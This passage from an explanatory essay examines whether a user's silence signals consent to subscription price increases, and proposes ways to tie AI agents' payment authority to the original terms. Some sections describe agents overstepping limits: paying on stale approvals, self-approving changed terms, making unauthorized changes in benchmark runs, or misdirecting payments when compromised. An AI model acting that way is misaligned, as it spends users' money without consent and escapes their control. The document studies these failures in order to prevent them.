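The legal harm is less certain. Some courts would treat an email to the right address as sufficient notice even if nobody opened it, so the agent's reading it changes little there. It matters more where the result depends on what the customer knew or should have expected. For example, a European user who asks the bank for a refund under the expectation test has a weaker case if their own agent read about the new price a month earlier, and the agent's log may be the best evidence against them.

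The harm comes from reading the notice and saying nothing about it. An agent that never opened the seller's mail would avoid some of that harm, but it would also miss the increase. And if a user has asked an agent to manage subscriptions, "has reason to know" may cover an email the agent could have read but didn't.

Section 5.03 attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal only for the principal's legal relations with third parties, such as the seller. Between the user and the agent, the agent's authority to pay $16 still depends on whether it reasonably believes that the user wants the payment. The silence of a user who has never heard of the new price gives the agent no reason to believe that, and the agent knows it didn't pass the notice on. A poorly designed agent could still apply the seller's reasoning to its own authority and conclude that the user was notified because the agent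 read the notice, and agreed because the user didn't object.

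## What studies of subscription inertia say about silence

Economists test the assumption that customers who object will act by looking for cases where the product stays the same but the result of doing nothing changes. People who want a service should mostly keep it either way. Others keep it through *inertia*, meaning that they stay with an existing arrangement whether or not they would choose it now, and many of them should leave once staying requires action.

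### When the card runs out

When a payment card expires, the subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep a service going. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services through the records of a payment card network. Each subscriber got a replacement card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month for two months around a replacement. Grocery and gas purchases on the account recovered completely, so the subscribers hadn't simply moved their spending to another card.

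The researchers then modeled how long people would have stayed if they had been paying attention. In their model, a subscriber makes a real decision in some months and lets the plan renew in the others. Across the ten services, modeled subscribers made a decision in an average of 18% of months, or about once every five and a half months. The rate ranged from 4.5% at the service with the least attentive subscribers to 50% at the one with the most attentive.

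On these estimates, inertia raised the sellers' revenue by an average of 87%, ranging from 14% to 230%. At the service with the largest effect, subscriptions lasted 14.2 months on average, but would have lasted 3.9 months if subscribers had been fully attentive. On a $10-a-month plan, the average subscriber would spend about $100 on those extra months.

Among the 1.4% of customers who had used their card for a cash advance, the ratio of revenue with inertia to revenue without it was 75% higher on average. Cash advances are an expensive way to borrow, and the researchers treat using one as a sign of low financial sophistication. Silence may therefore be the weakest evidence of consent when it comes from the people an unwanted charge hurts most.

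*Inactive Consumers in Subscription Markets* (2022), by the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, reports a similar pattern in 117,000 subscriptions to 1,225 services over three years. Subscribers whose card payment failed at least once were 70% more likely to let the subscription end. After 1,000 days, 14% of their subscriptions were still running, compared with 32% of other subscriptions. Money trouble could have caused both the failed payments and the cancellations, but in a separate survey only 7% of people with a failed payment blamed a lack of funds.

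Both studies have the same weakness. A failed payment makes the customer think about the service, but it also makes cancellation the default. Someone who wants to keep the service but never enters a new card number counts as having left. Einav and colleagues found that about 20% of accounts that lapsed for two months or more came back within the 25 months they observed, so some of those departures were probably accidental. But if inertia can end a subscription somebody wants as well as prolong one they don't, doing nothing is still poor evidence of whether a customer wants the service.

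### A newspaper trial that ended by itself

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, avoided most of this problem by running an experiment. Between May and August 2018, about 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper saw a randomly chosen trial offer. Trials lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99. Some became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and others ended automatically. After the trial, everyone faced the same prices, €19.99 for the first two months and €34.99 a month after that. Readers whose trial had lapsed could subscribe again with a click, from an email or at the paywall, so those who wanted the paper were unlikely to lose it by forgetting.

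For several months after the trial, offering automatic renewal increased the days readers spent as subscribers by 20% to 38%, compared with offering a trial that ended by itself. The researchers estimate that an inert subscriber who wants to leave has an 85% chance of failing to cancel in any given month. At that rate, about six in ten of these subscribers would still be paying three months later.

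Many of these subscribers made little use of the paper. Among readers who took the two-week trial for €0.99 and still had a subscription afterward, 91% of those who had renewed by choice visited the website in the next two weeks, compared with 49% of those on automatic renewal. Someone who pays for a newspaper and never opens it is probably not a satisfied customer, though the groups were small (75 and 85 people) and two weeks is a short time.

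The experiment's main finding is more favorable to sellers. Many readers saw the trap coming. During the trial period, 35% fewer people subscribed when the offer renewed automatically, and over the whole study the newspaper ended up with 23% fewer subscribers. According to the researchers' model, a little under half of readers are inert, and about nine in ten of the inert know it. (This also means that the revenue gains in the card study are probably too high as a guide to what sellers earn from automatic renewal, because that study took the set of subscribers as given.)

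A seller could reasonably argue that, under the original terms, customers who sign up knowing they will forget to cancel have accepted the risk of paying for some unwanted months and don't need protection from it. That argument doesn't cover a later price increase, say from €34.99 to €50 a month, because the readers accepted the risk at prices they could see before they signed up.

The readers who best understood the risk were the most likely to refuse the offer. In the model, the share of people unaware of their own inertia was up to five times its normal level among those who took the automatic renewal offer. An agent managing an existing subscription is therefore more likely than average to work for someone who overestimates how quickly they would object.

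### Renewal letters with last year's price

So far, the question has been whether people keep paying a known price. Changed terms are a harder test, and the card study has little evidence on them. Two of its ten services raised the price of their basic plan once, by $1 or $2 a month, and cancellations hardly changed. Customers may not have minded, but if fewer than one subscriber in five makes a decision in a given month, cancellations would hardly change at first even if many people disliked the increase.

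British insurance gives better evidence, because most home and car policies there renew each year at a price the insurer chooses. *Encouraging consumers to act at renewal* (Adams, Baker and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of different renewal notices on about 300,000 customers of one home insurer and two motor insurers. The researchers ran it for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. A standard letter gave the new price. Other versions added last year's premium or a leaflet on shopping around, or used simpler wording. One of the motor insurers also sent some customers a reminder two weeks later.

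At the home insurer, average prices were rising by more than 5%. For policies covering both building and contents, adding last year's premium to the letter raised the share of customers who switched or negotiated by 3.2 percentage points, which is 11% to 18% more people than with the standard letter. Among the quarter of customers with the largest percentage price increases, the share rose by 4.7 points.

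The added line gave only the old price, which the customers had already been paying. If everyone who stayed silent after the standard letter had considered the increase and accepted it, the line would have made no difference. But at least three customers in a hundred would not have stayed silent if they had seen the old price. The true number is probably higher, because the line could only affect people who read the letter, and over a quarter of the customers surveyed either hadn't read it or didn't remember getting one.

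In the same survey, only 19% of home insurance customers could give last year's premium to within 10% two to three months after renewing, and 58% said they didn't know it. Only 29% could give the current premium. Few people who remember neither price can object to an increase. An agent that stores the baseline terms has last year's premium, which most of these customers couldn't recall.

People who object to price increases should also react more to large ones. The size of the increase made little difference at the home insurer. Among customers with combined cover, 27% of those with the smallest increases said they had shopped around, compared with 30% of those with the largest. Customers of the motor insurer in the survey behaved very differently. The share who shopped around rose from 62% to 81% as the increases got larger, and 47% of all customers switched or negotiated.

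Silence therefore means different things in the two markets, because motor customers who renew have often looked at other offers and decided to stay, while most home customers haven't looked. The exact gap is uncertain, since the surveys covered only two companies and had low response rates (15% for home and 7% for motor). But a rule that gives silence the same weight in every kind of contract will be wrong for at least one kind.

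Reminders by letter, email and text message had no statistically significant effect on switching or negotiating at the motor insurer that tried them. In the survey, however, reminder letters raised shopping around by 10.6 percentage points, and Adams and colleagues suggest that many of the people who shopped around found they already had a good deal. The result may not apply to customers who pay less attention. In earlier FCA research, reminders encouraged people to move their savings when interest rates fell.

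### Prices that rise because people stay

At three home insurers, customers of five years' standing paid on average 70% more than new ones, according to Adams and colleagues. At one of these firms, the researchers could check whether long-standing customers cost more to insure, and found that they didn't.

A later FCA investigation found out why. Most firms used complex pricing methods to identify the customers least likely to switch, then raised those customers' prices year after year (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025, *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*). The industry calls this *price walking*. The regulator estimated that about six million people paid too much because they didn't shop around, and that they could save around £1.2 billion a year, or £200 each (reported in Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*).

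The insurer raised the price because the customer hadn't reacted to earlier increases, so treating further silence as agreement is circular. It would let the insurer pick out the customers least likely to notice, charge them more, and treat their failure to notice as consent.

Since January 2022, British home and motor insurers have not been allowed to offer renewing customers a higher price than equivalent new customers. The average gap between the two prices in home insurance fell from £95.38 to £49.17, though Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on overall home insurance prices. The FCA doesn't think the remaining gap shows widespread price walking, the practice of raising prices for customers each time they renew. The ban doesn't cover other subscriptions, and the studies here don't show how many sellers of storage or software set prices this way.

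Before the ban, the FCA applied the approach from its trials by requiring insurers, from April 2017, to print last year's premium on every renewal notice. An FCA article on the results cites an estimate, based on 22 million transactions, that the rule saved consumers around £185 million a year. Part of the saving came from insurers, who seem to have limited price increases in home and motor insurance because they expected customers to notice. But in pet insurance, renewal prices rose faster than they would have without the rule.

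In the trial, the extra line had prompted people to act, but under the rule, switching and negotiating unexpectedly fell for home insurance, according to the FCA's summary of the evaluation. (The summary is inconsistent on this, and says in one place that they rose by less than predicted.) One possible reason is anchoring, in which a number influences the judgments people make after seeing it. The average increase on a home renewal notice was £16, while people said they would need to save £29 before it was worth switching. Seeing such a small increase, some may have decided not to look any further.

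Comparing a premium only with last year's also hides gradual increases. A customer whose premium rises by £16 five years running sees an increase below £29 each time, but the annual premium ends up £80 higher. Adams and colleagues had noted that last year's price is a poor benchmark for people who already pay too much, and suggested research on showing customers how prices had changed since they joined. A user could be less likely to object if an agent says "this is £16 more than last year" than if it gives the increase since the user last approved the price.

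### A drug plan nobody chose

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from Medicare Part D, the US government's prescription drug insurance program. Low-income people who qualify and don't choose a plan get one at random. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) uses this random assignment to compare people whose default suited them with people whose default didn't.

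Only 16% chose a plan when they first qualified, according to an early summary of the research, *Who Makes an Active Choice* (2020). Five years later, just a third of those with an assigned plan had chosen to leave it. When the default changed, 92% moved to the new plan. If their earlier silence had shown a preference for the old plan, perhaps because they had grown used to it or had adapted their prescriptions to it, most of them should have stayed in it.

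Brot-Goldberg and colleagues describe passivity as "extremely insensitive" to how good the default was, even when following it meant that people would take substantially less medication. So we can't safely assume that people would speak up about something important. The figures won't carry over to AI agents, because choosing drug insurance is much harder than canceling a storage plan, and the people studied were older and poorer than most users of AI agents.

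When a plan closed, 25.6% of people who had made an active choice in the past chose a new plan themselves, compared with 7.7% of those who had always taken the default, according to a summary by Healthcare Economist, a blog. An agent can therefore give slightly more weight to the silence of a user who has cancelled or switched things before, but only slightly, since about three quarters of the active choosers did nothing the next time. In a working-paper version, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the variation in active choice to temporary changes in a person's attention. Whether someone objects in a given month may depend mostly on what else is going on in their life.

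The same version concludes that these people would probably benefit from defaults designed for their good. That supports building agents that do something sensible when the user is silent, but it doesn't mean the silent user has made a decision.

### Five reasons for staying

Researchers disagree about why people keep their subscriptions, and the reason affects what an agent can infer from a user's silence. Suppose a user has paid $10 a month for storage for three years without complaint, and the price is now going up to $16.

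| Why the user stayed | What the past silence suggests about $16 |
|---|---|
| The user forgot about the plan. | Nothing. |
| The user meant to cancel but kept putting it off. | The user probably objects. |
| Leaving was too much effort. | The user might leave if the agent did the work. |
| The user was satisfied. | The user liked the plan at $10, which is some reason to expect tolerance of a small increase. |
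| The user decided that the plan wasn't worth watching. | The user accepts small changes without hearing about them, but was counting on there being no large ones. |

Forgetting is the best-supported explanation for subscription inertia. *Selling Subscriptions* considers inattention the more important cause, though it calls its evidence circumstantial. It also cites a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated what they spent on subscriptions. In the Danish survey, 22% of people said that they had kept paying for something they no longer used, that they weren't getting enough value from a subscription, or both.

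Delay is hard to tell apart from forgetting, because in both cases the customer does nothing. Miller and colleagues combine the two into a single probability of inaction. An agent could sometimes separate them, for example if the user had written "must cancel the storage thing" in an email last spring. The user's silence since then would be very weak evidence of agreement.

The effort of canceling matters, but it explains less than people often suppose. Einav and colleagues also tried a model in which customers are fully attentive but find leaving costly. It fitted the data almost as well and put the revenue gain from inertia even higher, at 120%. But the fit required costs that were sometimes implausibly large relative to the service's value to a new subscriber. The newspaper experiment put the cost of canceling at about 22 euro cents, even though readers had to phone, write or use a contact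 form. It also ruled out known switching costs as the only explanation.

The effort that deters people can also be smaller than they think. Home insurance customers who didn't shop around tended to overestimate how long it would take and underestimate the benefit. Only 2% of them expected to save more than £50, while 59% of those who negotiated a lower price saved at least that much. People who negotiate may have more to gain than others, so the comparison may exaggerate how far the others underestimated their savings, but this probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

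An agent can make canceling easier. A user who kept a plan because canceling took half an hour on the phone might well drop it if they only had to answer "no" to a message. The terms they tolerated when canceling was hard are therefore a poor guide to what they would approve now.

*Satisfaction* explains some of the silence. The motor customers who looked around and stayed made a choice, as did the readers who renewed the newspaper themselves. Use is often a better sign of satisfaction than silence is. If the user has uploaded files every week for three years, the agent has good reason to think they still want storage, though not that they want it at $16. Low use is harder to interpret. It probably means that a newspaper subscription is wasted, but a backup may be serving its purpose even if nobody opens it.

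For standing authority, the most interesting explanation of subscription inertia is that people sensibly decide not to keep track of their subscriptions. Checking every renewal of a $10 plan could take more time than the savings are worth. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) gives a formal theory along these lines, in which sellers choose the length of a free trial partly for its effect on customers' attention. This explanation gives an agent its best argument for paying a small increase without asking, since someone who has decided not to think about their storage plan would presumably not want a message about a 50-cent increase.

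But choosing not to watch for changes is sensible only when the person expects them to be small, and an increase of $72 a year may not be small. The Medicare results also count against this as a general explanation, because people who were deliberately limiting their attention would have watched more closely when their medication was at stake.

### What a quiet month is worth

A rough calculation shows how much an agent can learn from silence. Let *a* be the share of users who would accept the new terms, and *m* the chance that a user who objects will act in a given month. After *n* months without a complaint, the chance that the user accepts the terms is

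a ÷ (a + (1 − a)(1 − m)ⁿ)

In the earlier example, sixty out of a hundred subscribers would accept $16 and forty would cancel, so before observing any silence, the agent should put the chance of acceptance at 60%. The studies give some plausible values for *m*.

| Chance that an objector acts in a month | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (least attentive service in the card study) | 61% | 66% | 72% |
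| 15% (inert newspaper readers) | 64% | 80% | 91% |
| 18% (average in the card study) | 65% | 83% | 94% |
| 50% (most attentive service in the card study) | 75% | 99% | Over 99% |

At the average service, a month of silence after a notice raises the estimate only from 60% to 65%. A year of silence is fairly strong evidence, but by then the user has paid an extra $72. An agent that has to decide before the first $16 payment can use only the first column, unless the seller gives unusually long notice.

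The count also has to start when the user could have learned of the change. Three years of silence at $10 don't show that the user accepts a new price, because the user had no chance to object to it during that time.

In some respects, the figures overstate how strongly silence suggests acceptance. The formula treats each month as a new chance to act, but some people may hardly ever look, so even a long silence from them means little. It also assumes that anyone who looks and objects will cancel, but people who find canceling too much trouble won't. The 60% is invented, and an agent would need to replace it with an estimate based on other evidence, such as the user's own words or past decisions.

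If the user has no chance of finding out about the change, *m* is zero and the estimate stays at 60% forever. A user is roughly in this position when their agent files the seller's email and pays from an account the user seldom checks.

### People who have handed the job to software

All of these studies followed people who managed their own subscriptions and policies. None measured what happens when someone tells an AI agent to handle renewals, which could shift the results in either direction.

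An agent that reads every notice and reports the important ones would prevent much of the forgetting. If its report showed the old and new prices side by side and gave the user an easy way to refuse, the user's silence would be stronger evidence of consent than that of almost anyone in these studies. It still wouldn't be conclusive. Most home insurance customers did nothing even when the letter showed last year's premium, and the trial can't show how many of them were content.

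On the other hand, people who delegate a task usually stop watching it, so their chance of noticing a price increase on their own could well be lower than the 18% in the card study. Some of them may resemble the newspaper readers who refused the subscription because they knew they would forget. A person with an agent can instead subscribe and rely on the agent to notice when something changes. That user's silence shows only that they are waiting for the agent to speak up. If the agent takes the silence as approval, the user and the agent are each relying on the other to object.

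## Tying an authorization to the terms it was given on

When the user and the agent each wait for the other to object, a payment can go through on terms that nobody approved. Software can prevent this by recording the facts an authorization depends on, called its *premises*, and refusing to pay if any of them changes. For the storage plan, the premises might be a price of $10, no ads and the right to cancel any month.

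### The check from start to finish

An agent that works this way goes through five steps:

1. Save the baseline terms when the user gives the instruction. The agent keeps the price schedule, the seller's name, the promises on the sales page and the user's own words, with a dated copy of each page.
2. Fetch the current terms before each renewal, from the plan page, the account settings and the seller's recent emails.
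3. Compare the two sets term by term, measuring the price against the one the user last approved.
4. Work out which permissions depend on the terms that changed.
5. Check again at the moment of payment, because the seller can change the terms, or the user can withdraw the instruction, after the earlier check.

The fourth step matters because an agent often has several permissions on one account. Suppose the user also lets the agent buy extra space at $2 per 100 GB and upload signed client contracts. If the seller starts scanning files to choose ads, the agent should stop uploading contracts, whatever happens to the renewal. If the plan's price rises to $16, the permission to buy extra space is in doubt along with the renewal, since the space is useless without the plan. An agent that drops all three permissions after any change will make the user repeat approvals that the change didn't affect.

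If the seller bills the card directly, the last check has to come while there is still time to cancel.

### Written limits in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, gives merchants and payment companies a common way to check what a user has allowed an agent to buy. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers the money, and the company that supplies the card details or other payment credential checks it, sometimes together with the card network.

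Either mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate approves one finished order at one price. An open mandate, which AP2 defines as one that has "not yet been bound to a particular action", sets limits that a later order must meet. If the user is present, they sign the closed mandates directly. To let the agent act alone, the user signs open mandates, and the agent later adds closed ones signed with its own key. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant and payment companies to check the order against the user's limits in deterministic code, so an agent can't get an exception by arguing for one.

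Standing authority needs open mandates. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines several limits for them, including these:

| Limit | What the payment must satisfy | For the storage plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The charge is no higher than the maximum, and no lower than the minimum if there is one. | At most $10 |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the number of payments is within the maximum. | Monthly, up to 12 times |
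| Budget | This charge plus all earlier ones under the mandate is within the total. | $120 |
| Allowed payees | The payee is on the user's list. | The storage company |
| Execution date | The payment falls within a set period. | January to December |

The limits work best together. Suppose the user sets only the recurrence limit and the $120 budget, and the price rises from $10 to $16 after three payments. The agent can make five more payments, for a total of $110, before the budget stops the next one. The user has then paid $30 more than at the old price. A $10 maximum would have stopped the first $16 charge. The minimum is better left out, because it could block the renewal after a price cut.

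None of these limits covers the product. The open checkout mandate does, but AP2 defines only two limits for it, one on which merchants the agent may use and one on which items it may buy and how many. The merchant matches items by their ID, so if the storage company adds ads to its basic plan or halves the space but keeps the plan's ID, the order still matches. In AP2's own example, the merchant's signed order for a pair of sneakers includes a 30-day return policy, but neither limit covers returns, so an order that allowed no returns would also pass.

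Developers can add their own limits if they specify a name, a data format and a way to evaluate each one. A developer could add "no ads" as a limit, but it would work only if sellers stated in the signed order whether a plan has ads and merchants' software could evaluate the limit.

AP2 also doesn't fully support monthly orders yet. The payment mandate has a recurrence limit, but the rule for matching items doesn't support using one open checkout mandate for several orders. An agent is also not supposed to present another open mandate until the previous one has been rejected, so that it can't use one approval for several purchases. The documentation doesn't make clear how a monthly renewal would satisfy both rules. The recommended expiry is the shortest that lets the agent finish its task, and the example mandates last one hour. A standing renewal never finishes, so somebody has to choose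 an expiry date. One year would be a sensible choice for the storage plan, because the user would then review the terms at least once a year.

If an order doesn't meet the limits of the standing authorization, the merchant or the credential company can return an error and bring the user back to give a one-time approval for the finished order.

Raising a limit creates a different problem, because the old mandate may still work after the user signs a new one. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for batches of business payments. One of its conditions is that signing a credential again must not refill its allowance, so all credentials that still work must draw on the same running total. Suppose the user has spent $50 of a $120 budget and signs a new mandate for $144 after a price rise. AP2 counts spending separately for each mandate, so unless the credential company links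 the two, the agent could spend the remaining $70 as well as the new $144.

The main example from Zheng and colleagues shows how payments can go to the wrong people under a cap on money, even when the total is right. An agent has to make payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, and the payer allows a change of recipient for one of them. A cap on money sent to replacement recipients has to be at least 12 so that the largest payment can change recipient. In the worst case, the payer changes the recipient of that payment, but a compromised agent still pays the old one. It also redirects all three small payments, so 24 units go to the wrong people. A limit of one replacement payment reduces that to 16. For a subscription, this is a reason to limit the number of payments as well as the amount. Zheng and colleagues did not test their method with AP2.

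Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body whose members include Visa and Mastercard. Two FIDO working groups, one on agent authentication and one on payments, are developing the next version. According to AP2's documentation, card networks are expected to issue special payment tokens for agents' purchases. If networks enforced the amount and recurrence limits through such tokens, they could decline a $16 storage charge and still approve the electricity bill. This would protect only payments made through the protocol, not ordinary charges to a stored card.

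### Terms with version numbers

AP2 records what the user allows, but the agent also needs a reliable way to find out what the seller has changed. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a format for this. The format is for AI agents that use services run by other agents. Its examples concern data handling rather than prices, but it could also describe a subscription.

The service publishes its terms as numbered versions, each divided into clauses. A clause keeps the same identifier from one version to the next unless its meaning changes, in which case the service must retire the old identifier and assign a new one. Suppose version 2.1 of the storage terms has the clauses "monthly-cancellation", "no-ads" and "billing-data", and version 2.2 has "monthly-cancellation", "ads-on-file-page" and "billing-data". The agent can tell from the identifiers that only the ad clause changed, without comparing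 two long contracts word by word.

The agent then writes a consent record that names the exact version of the terms and has an entry for every clause, so that the agent can't skip an awkward one unnoticed. The agent can accept the terms, reject them, or accept some and dispute others. A disputed clause blocks only the features that depend on it. The record can be set to lapse when the service publishes a new version, and the agent then has to process the new terms before using the service again. The record can also lapse when the agent changes, for example because its developer replaces the underlying model, since the new model might interpret a clause differently.

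Kadaboina used a computer to check a formal model of this process, with up to three policy versions and two changes to the agent. The agent never used the service without a consent record in any sequence the checker explored. This is good evidence for the logic, but the check did not test whether an agent understands the clauses.

A user with a standing renewal needs more than this, because the new consent comes from the agent. In Kadaboina's demonstration, Google's Gemini model read three clauses and recorded that it understood and accepted them, and no person took part. An agent that renewed its own authority this way would be widening it without asking, just as it would by treating the last price it paid as the new baseline. The format lets an agent escalate a decision, and a developer could require an agent with standing authority to do so whenever a clause the user relied on has changed.

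Asking the user to accept the whole document again would achieve little. Kadaboina built a system for a consumer technology company that blocked people until they accepted the latest terms, and the median user spent less than four seconds on the screen. Clause identifiers allow the agent to show the user just the one sentence that changed.

The larger weakness is that the method depends on the seller to publish changes faithfully. The seller decides whether a clause's meaning has changed and the clause therefore needs a new identifier. If a seller rewrote "no-ads" to permit "occasional partner offers" and kept the identifier, an agent that compared only identifiers would miss the change. Each version also carries a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so an agent that also checked the hash would notice that something had changed. But the hash covers only the clause list and the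 web address of the full terms, so the seller could edit the text at that address without changing the hash.

Kadaboina assumes good faith and expects the first uses to be inside companies where both sides trust each other. The threat model leaves out services that attract customers with generous terms and then tighten them, or that swap terms between acceptance and use. Such trust is less likely in consumer subscriptions. Backblaze disclosed its narrower backups only in release notes, and a company that does that might not publish a new clause either. An agent should therefore keep its own copy of the full terms and compare it with the current ones too.

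### A graph of what depends on what

A list of changed clauses still doesn't tell the agent which approvals to keep. The Authorization Closure Graph, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, developed for agents whose users change their instructions partway through a task, is the most complete method for working this out. It records three kinds of item:

- *Authority* is something the user has permitted, such as a maximum price.
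- *Evidence* is a fact from a trusted source, such as the airline's current fare.
- A *derived* item follows from the others, such as the amount the agent is about to pay.

Arrows run from each item to the items that depend on it. Every item has a version number, and a derived item also stores the version numbers of the items it came from, which Wang and colleagues call its parents. If a parent changes, the derived item goes out of date and the system must recompute it. A change affects only the items that can be reached by following the arrows from the changed item.

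Being up to date is separate from being authorized. A derived item *v* is authorized according to one of three rules, which the developer chooses in advance:

| Rule | Formula | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Inherit | auth(v) = avail(v) × Π auth(u) | The item adds no new consequence for the user. |
| Bounded | auth(v) = avail(v) × b(v) × Π auth(u) | The user has set a limit. |
| Confirm | auth(v) = avail(v) × q(v) | The item is a new consequence that needs its own approval. |

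Each term is 0 or 1. avail(v) is 1 if the item is up to date, and Π auth(u) is 1 only if all the parents that carry the user's permission are authorized. If there are no such parents, the first two rules give 0, so a fact alone can never authorize anything. b(v) is 1 if the item is within the limit, and q(v) is 1 if the user has approved this exact value in its current version.

The main example is an airfare. The user has set a cap of $100, and the current fare is $80. The payment depends on both and follows the Bounded rule. It is up to date and within the cap, and the cap is in force, so its authorization is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. When the airline raises the fare to $120, the payment goes out of date, and the system recomputes it as $120. The payment is then up to date again but over the cap, so its authorization is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0.

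The agent can't book the ticket until the user raises the cap. The system shows the user the booking, the new fare, the $20 by which it exceeds the cap, and what the approval would cover. If the agent is booking for two passengers and only one fare has gone up, the approval for the other passenger's ticket remains valid.

The Confirm rule covers consequences that a price limit would miss. Suppose a traveler pays a $348 fare with a nonrefundable $500 certificate. Approving the payment doesn't obviously mean accepting the loss of the remaining $152, so the system asks about that separately. In the storage example, a twelve-month contract at $10 a month would pass a $10 monthly limit, but if the developer put the total commitment under Confirm, the agent would have to ask about the $120.

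The rules also differ when a price goes up and comes back down. Under Bounded, a fare that returns to $80 is authorized again at once, which fits the view that a silver buyer's authority resumes if the price returns to its earlier level. Under Confirm, the earlier approval doesn't carry over, even at the same price, because it applied to an older version of the terms. This is cautious, and for a subscription it would sometimes lead to an unnecessary question.

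When items are missing, the system requests only those that don't follow, through Inherit rules alone, from another missing item. Suppose the agent lacks the current monthly price, the quarterly total, the yearly total and the user's approval of new data-sharing terms. The totals follow from the price, so the system fetches the price from the seller and asks the user only about the data-sharing terms. Wang and colleagues prove that this is the smallest request that covers everything missing at that moment. It doesn't guarantee the shortest conversation, since the new price may exceed a limit and lead to another question.

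The agent can't grant itself permission. Evidence has to come from a source the developer has declared trustworthy, and only an authenticated answer from the user can change the user's authority. Just before acting, the system checks the versions once more and holds the action back if any have changed.

### How the graph performed

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent uses tools to change orders and reservations for a simulated customer. They ran three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. In 75 of the 492 runs without any safeguard, agents made at least one change that broke policy or lacked proper authorization. With the graph, they did so in 8 runs.

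Blocking everything would also prevent unsafe changes, so the share of tasks that agents completed without one is more informative:

| Model | Airline, no safeguard | Airline, graph | Retail, no safeguard | Retail, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0% | 80.0% | 86.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 50.0% | 64.0% | 59.6% | 69.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 50.0% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 82.5% |

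The graph improved results in five of the six comparisons and slightly worsened them in the other. The gains were largest for airline tasks, where one changed date can alter a fare, a refund and a passenger's options. Each agent attempted each task only once, so small differences mean little. Two AI reviewers judged whether the changes were safe, and a person settled their disagreements. The tasks are also single conversations, whereas a renewal may come two years after the instruction.

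The researchers built a second test, ClosureBench, to compare ways of handling a change. They took 17 actions that agents had proposed in τ²-bench and gave each a set of approvals and facts that depended on one another. Then they altered some of these, for example by withdrawing a permission or by changing a fact and then changing it back. The results cover 936 cases. Each method could get answers about at most four missing items.

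| Method | After a change, it... | Correct outcome with no unsafe action | Cases with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale approval | relies on the old approval | 25.0% | 702 |
| Fresh approval | discards all earlier approvals and starts again | 25.0% | 0 |
| Full repair | keeps unaffected approvals and requests every missing item | 69.4% | 0 |
| Authorization Closure Graph | keeps unaffected approvals and requests the smallest set | 91.7% | 0 |

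An agent acts on stale approval if it pays $16 because the user once said "keep it renewed". Acting on stale approval led to the expected end result in 87.5% of cases, apparently because the user would often have said yes. An evaluation that looked only at end results would therefore have rated this behavior highly, even though the agent didn't wait for the user's answer.

An agent that relied on fresh approval never acted unsafely, but it usually used up its allowed questions before finishing. With sixteen answers allowed, its completion rate was only 75%. An agent using the graph reached 75% with one answer and 100% with eight. When the graph didn't require separate approval for consequences such as the lost $152, the agent acted unsafely in 351 cases.

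The test somewhat favors the graph, because the same researchers designed both and the cases have up to eight parallel branches of approvals, with chains of facts up to six long. A single storage plan has perhaps ten terms and one or two permissions. Asking for approval again from scratch might take one message, and a developer could reasonably prefer that to maintaining a graph. The graph is more useful for an agent that manages thirty subscriptions, a shared family budget and several cards, where one new fact can affect many approvals.

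### One approval has to cover the exact payment

An agent can keep perfect records and still pay wrongly if it combines parts of different approvals, or if an approval ends just after the check. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule for the moment when an action becomes permanent, called *commit-time authorization*. At that moment, at least one complete justification has to cover the exact action. A complete justification has five parts, and a storage renewal would need all of them:

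| Part | For a $10 renewal |
|---|---|
| A live grant | The user's instruction is still in force. |
| Current premises | The plan still has the price, features and seller on which the user gave that instruction. |
| Finished dependencies | Anything the approval was waiting for has happened, such as a spouse's agreement. |
| An exact match | The charge is for this plan, this amount and this account. |
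| A permitted route | Nobody has cancelled the session or task through which the agent is paying. |

All five parts have to belong to the same approval. Suppose the user approves the plan at $10 in January, approves a price increase to $12 in June, and withdraws the June approval the next day. A careless system might check separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval matches the current price. The January approval passes the first check and the withdrawn June approval passes the second, so the system pays $12 without a live approval for that price. Under Santos-Grueiro's rule, the agent has to stop. The rule still allows a payment after one approval has lapsed if another complete approval covers it.

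The timing of the check also matters. Santos-Grueiro tested several safeguards on three small test systems, running 24 cases through each safeguard, twelve of which should have been refused. With no safeguard, all twelve unauthorized actions went through. A last-minute check of the item being changed still let nine through, because it missed problems such as a forged approval or a change just after the check. None got through when the system checked the whole justification in the same step as the action. For a renewal, then, confirming that the price is still $10 is not enough, because the user may have said "don't renew" an hour earlier.

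A single step is hard to arrange when one company holds the user's approval and another takes the payment. Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, which the approval service issues for one exact action and the other system uses up when it acts. A virtual card that works for a single approved purchase is similar. A reservation can still be used until it expires, even if the user has changed their mind, so it should expire quickly. The extra checking took less than a thousandth of a second on average.

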